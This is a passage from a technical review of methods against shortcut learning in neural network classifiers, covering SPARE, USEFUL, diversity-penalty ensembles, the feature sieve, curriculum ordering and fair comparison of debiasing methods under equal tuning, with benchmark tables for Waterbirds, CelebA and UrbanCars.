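A second theorem applies slightly later, once the nearly linear network has converged. For examples that fit the shortcut, the core feature then contributes at most about √2 times the shortcut's noise-to-signal ratio divided by the core feature's. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. This is another case where a network relies more on the less noisy feature, which isn't necessarily the one that is easier to describe.

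Yang and colleagues turned the theory into a method, SPARE:

1. Train a network for one or two passes.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, choosing the number of clusters by how clearly they separate.
3. Start again, drawing examples from small clusters more often. At full strength, every cluster counts equally, so in a class with clusters of 950 and 50, an example from the small cluster is 19 times as likely to appear.

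The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars, in the last row, has two shortcuts, because both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour right for 99.5% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
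| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE's gain on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, is the most informative. According to Yang and colleagues, Just Train Twice finds too few of the exceptions and must weight them very heavily, which weakens the first shortcut but strengthens the second. SPARE puts the exceptions to both shortcuts into separate clusters and needs less extreme weights.

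Yang and colleagues used group labels to choose SPARE's clustering time on the benchmarks, so these results do not show that it works without them. They checked which pass recovered the most labelled exceptions in the validation set. Since the theory limits the search to one or two passes, this uses much less information than tuning Just Train Twice does. They also took the figures for earlier methods on Colored MNIST and UrbanCars from other publications, so the methods were not tuned equally.

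To test SPARE on data without a known shortcut, Yang and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes. They looked at the clusters after two, four, six and eight passes and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. After reweighting, accuracy on frog photographs that conflicted with this cue rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%. The gain may amount to only three photographs, since the accuracies reported for that frog group (69.2%, 80.8% and 92.3%) are what 18, 21 and 24 correct answers out of 26 would give.

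*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) introduces USEFUL, which also clusters the network's early outputs but is meant to raise accuracy on ordinary test data. After a few passes through the data, USEFUL splits each class into two clusters, duplicates every example in the cluster with the higher loss, and restarts training. The theory behind it assumes that some examples lack the easy feature but none contradict it, and that both the easy feature and the harder one remain valid at test time.

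The idea came from sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that takes the gradient at a point where the loss is slightly higher than at the current parameters. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns an easy and a hard feature at more similar speeds with this optimiser than with plain gradient descent. USEFUL doubles the examples that the network learns slowly, which is meant to have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that it improved ordinary accuracy with both optimisers on several image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

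If that holds more widely, neglecting hard features can reduce accuracy even when no shortcut fails. One extra copy is only a mild remedy for shortcuts, however. When a cue is right for 95% of examples, including every exception twice raises the core feature's signal from 0.095 to 0.172, about a third of its full value.

### When no exceptions exist

All these methods need examples in which the cue is wrong, or at least absent. If every waterbird in the training set appears over water, the group of waterbirds on land is empty and Group DRO has no examples there to weight. The biased network in Learning from Failure or Just Train Twice still misclassifies some images, but these are blurred, unusual or wrongly labelled, and repeating them does not favour the core feature. Clustering early outputs has the same limitation.

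On such data, a network that uses only the cue and one that uses only the core feature give the same answer to every training example. Reweighting the examples can't make one fit better than the other, so a remedy has to change something other than how the examples are weighted.

### Training models that must differ

A natural idea is to train several models and require them to be different. Plain ensembles do not achieve this when one feature is much simpler than the rest, because all their members rely on it. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore added a penalty for similarity. For each pair of models, the penalty measures how closely their input gradients align, where the input gradient shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed. The total loss is

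sum of the models' classification losses + λ × (alignment of input gradients, summed over pairs)

If one model responds mainly to the digit in an MNIST-CIFAR image, another can reduce the penalty by responding to the photograph. Teney and colleagues reported the best results at the time on image recognition with biased training data and on image recognition across visual styles.

A linear model shows a strength and a weakness of this penalty. Suppose a cue and a core feature both have size 1 and always match the label, and two models must each give every example a margin of 1. A linear model's input gradient is its list of parameters. Among all pairs of models with gradients at right angles, the pair with the smallest sum of squared parameters has one model that uses only the cue and one that uses only the core feature, as intended.

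Now let the cue have size 10. The smallest pair at right angles changes to the following.

| | Margin from the cue | Margin from the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 1.09 | −0.09 |

The gradients are still at right angles, but both models follow the cue whenever the two features conflict. Different gradients therefore do not guarantee that the models use different features. In this example, the failure comes from the difference in scale and the preference for small parameters. Rescaling the features would remove it, but in photographs nobody knows the scales in advance.

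Another approach uses unlabelled data in which the features come apart. D-BAT, a method from 2022, trains one model in the standard way and then a second model that must fit the same labels but disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, if the models give the positive label probabilities of p₁ and p₂, the extra loss for each unlabelled input is

−log[p₁ · (1 − p₂) + p₂ · (1 − p₁)]

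When the first model gives a probability of 0.99, this loss is 3.9 if the second model also gives 0.99, and 0.02 if it gives 0.01. The method depends on the choice of unlabelled inputs. If the cue and the core feature also agree on these inputs, the second model can disagree with the first only by getting them wrong, which conflicts with what it learns from similar labelled examples.

DivDis, also from 2022, trains several output layers on one shared network. All of them fit the training labels, while a penalty on mutual information pushes their predictions on the unlabelled data towards statistical independence. Two output layers may still agree on some inputs, as long as one's prediction does not help to predict the other's.

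These objectives don't determine which of the resulting models is right. If a model that uses brightness and one that uses animal shape both fit the training data, there is no basis in that data for choosing between them. Teney and colleagues note that doing well under changed conditions requires information that more examples of the same kind can't provide, such as data from several environments. For this extra information, DivDis uses the labels of a few inputs on which the output layers disagree. If one of two output layers is always right, a single such label identifies it, which requires far fewer labels than labelling groups throughout the training set. But the label helps only if one of the models has learned the core feature.

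The feature sieve of Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) produces a single model instead of several. A small auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from an early layer of the network. The early layers are then updated to make the classifier's predictions uninformative, which erases the features it used. Alternating these steps with normal training pushes the main network toward features that the auxiliary classifier cannot read from that early layer.

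With the sieve, the user makes the choice before training ends, by deciding which layer to read and how often to erase. The sieve relies on the assumption that a feature readable from an early layer is a shortcut. But when Nam and colleagues trained networks to name the colour of a digit, the easy feature was the correct one, and a sieve would have removed it. Checking whether the sieve has removed the right feature therefore requires some validation data in which the shortcut fails.

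### The order of the examples

Changing the order of the examples can also change what a network learns, without adding or removing any. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how people and small networks learned to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs had three features with two values each, which gives eight bugs. A rule based on one feature was right for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

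The 207 participants each saw 240 bugs in five blocks and learned the correct answer after every one. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose from 0 in the first block to 50% in the last. In the reverse order it fell from 50% to 0, and in the mixed order it stayed at 25%. Each bug appeared the same total number of times in all three orders. For each participant, the researchers trained a two-layer network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence, adding random noise to its hidden units. The table gives the share of learners whose answers in a final test best matched the rule and its exceptions.

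| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Mixed | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% |

In the mixed order, people and networks both learned the rule first and applied it to the exceptions, so they initially scored below 50% on them. Learners who started with only the rule did even worse on the exceptions at first, but more of them eventually learned the exceptions.

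The benefit to the networks was modest. Compared with the mixed order, the simple-to-complex order raised accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary bugs by 2.4 points. Average accuracy did not improve because there were three ordinary bugs for every exception, so the two changes canceled out.

Both effects could simply reflect what the networks had seen last. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks, ending every order with an extra block that contained 25% exceptions. The loss on ordinary bugs disappeared, and so did the reverse order's disadvantage on exceptions. The gain on exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 points, so recency explains only part of that gain.

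The researchers propose that a network which has learned the rule compresses its representation to the one feature the rule uses, and that a later rise in exceptions helps it represent the other features again. To test this, they first trained learners on a different set of bugs, using a rule based on either one feature or two. For networks, the simple-to-complex order then raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points after the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points after the two-feature rule. When they froze the hidden layer, the benefit was about 11 points after either rule, which supports the view that the difference between the two rules depends on what the hidden layer has learned.

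A second group of 1,027 people showed a similar pattern. After the one-feature rule, the simple-to-complex order raised the share of people who had learned the exceptions by the final block from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the two-feature rule, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%.

Gradient starvation offers a related explanation. Once a learner knows the rule, the ordinary bugs provide little signal. Exceptions make up half of the last block, as if each counted three times as much as in the mixed order. But every test bug had also appeared in training, so a network could succeed by memorising two exceptions. The study shows that order affects whether learners go beyond a simple rule, though it does not test whether order helps a network learn a core feature that works on new images.

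### Comparisons under equal tuning

Because the settings matter so much, a new method can appear better just because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), for example, takes its baseline results from the original publications where available. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives earlier methods the same tuning budget as its own only on datasets for which it found no published results.

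*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) applies the same random search to every baseline and uses group labels to select the final model for all of them, including methods designed to work without such labels. The comparison is consistent, but it cannot show how the methods would perform when nobody has identified the shortcut.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) comes closer to meeting both conditions, because it tunes every competing method and gives none of them shortcut labels for individual examples. All the methods work on the same frozen CLIP model, so they change how a classifier uses existing features, not how a network learns them. On UrbanCars, plain CLIP and RoboShot, an earlier correction method, scored 0% on images in which the background and the nearby object were both misleading.

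Realistic conditions also make tuning unreliable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. They used small training sets and a strong shortcut that also held in the validation data, so the validation sets contained too few exceptions to it to choose settings reliably. With 10 exceptions and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points, which would hide most of the gains reported for these methods.

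Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with correct labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very rare groups. The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training set to break the link between shortcut and label, was the most consistent. Bender had helped develop that method, so the result needs independent confirmation. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to an already biased network, instead of using it from the start of training as usual.

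Group DRO's gains therefore hold up best, provided it has correct group labels and enough regularisation. Several research groups have reproduced them on Waterbirds and CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues found that even these gains come mostly from the last layer in pretrained networks. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure keep their gains when a few labelled exceptions are available for tuning, but lost them in the test without group labels. None of these recent comparisons tests SPARE or the diversity methods with equal tuning and no group labels.

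*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested methods for making classifiers equally accurate across demographic groups, using seven datasets with five runs each. Well-tuned standard training often matched or beat these methods, and no method was best on every dataset. The comparison was not exactly equal, because the benchmark selected the standard models by a different criterion from the others. The fairness methods also have a different purpose from shortcut remedies.

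*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) recalibrated a standard network's outputs after training. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If 90% of training images with a drain show a collapsed lung and 10% of those without one do, the drain alone shifts the log-odds of a collapsed lung from −2.2 to 2.2. Recalibration is meant to remove such shifts from the outputs. It raised the standard network's overall score from 0.37 to 0.73, while last-layer retraining reached 0.56, or 0.62 with recalibration. At least on these images, the standard network had learned enough about the lungs that adjusting its outputs worked better than retraining its last layer.
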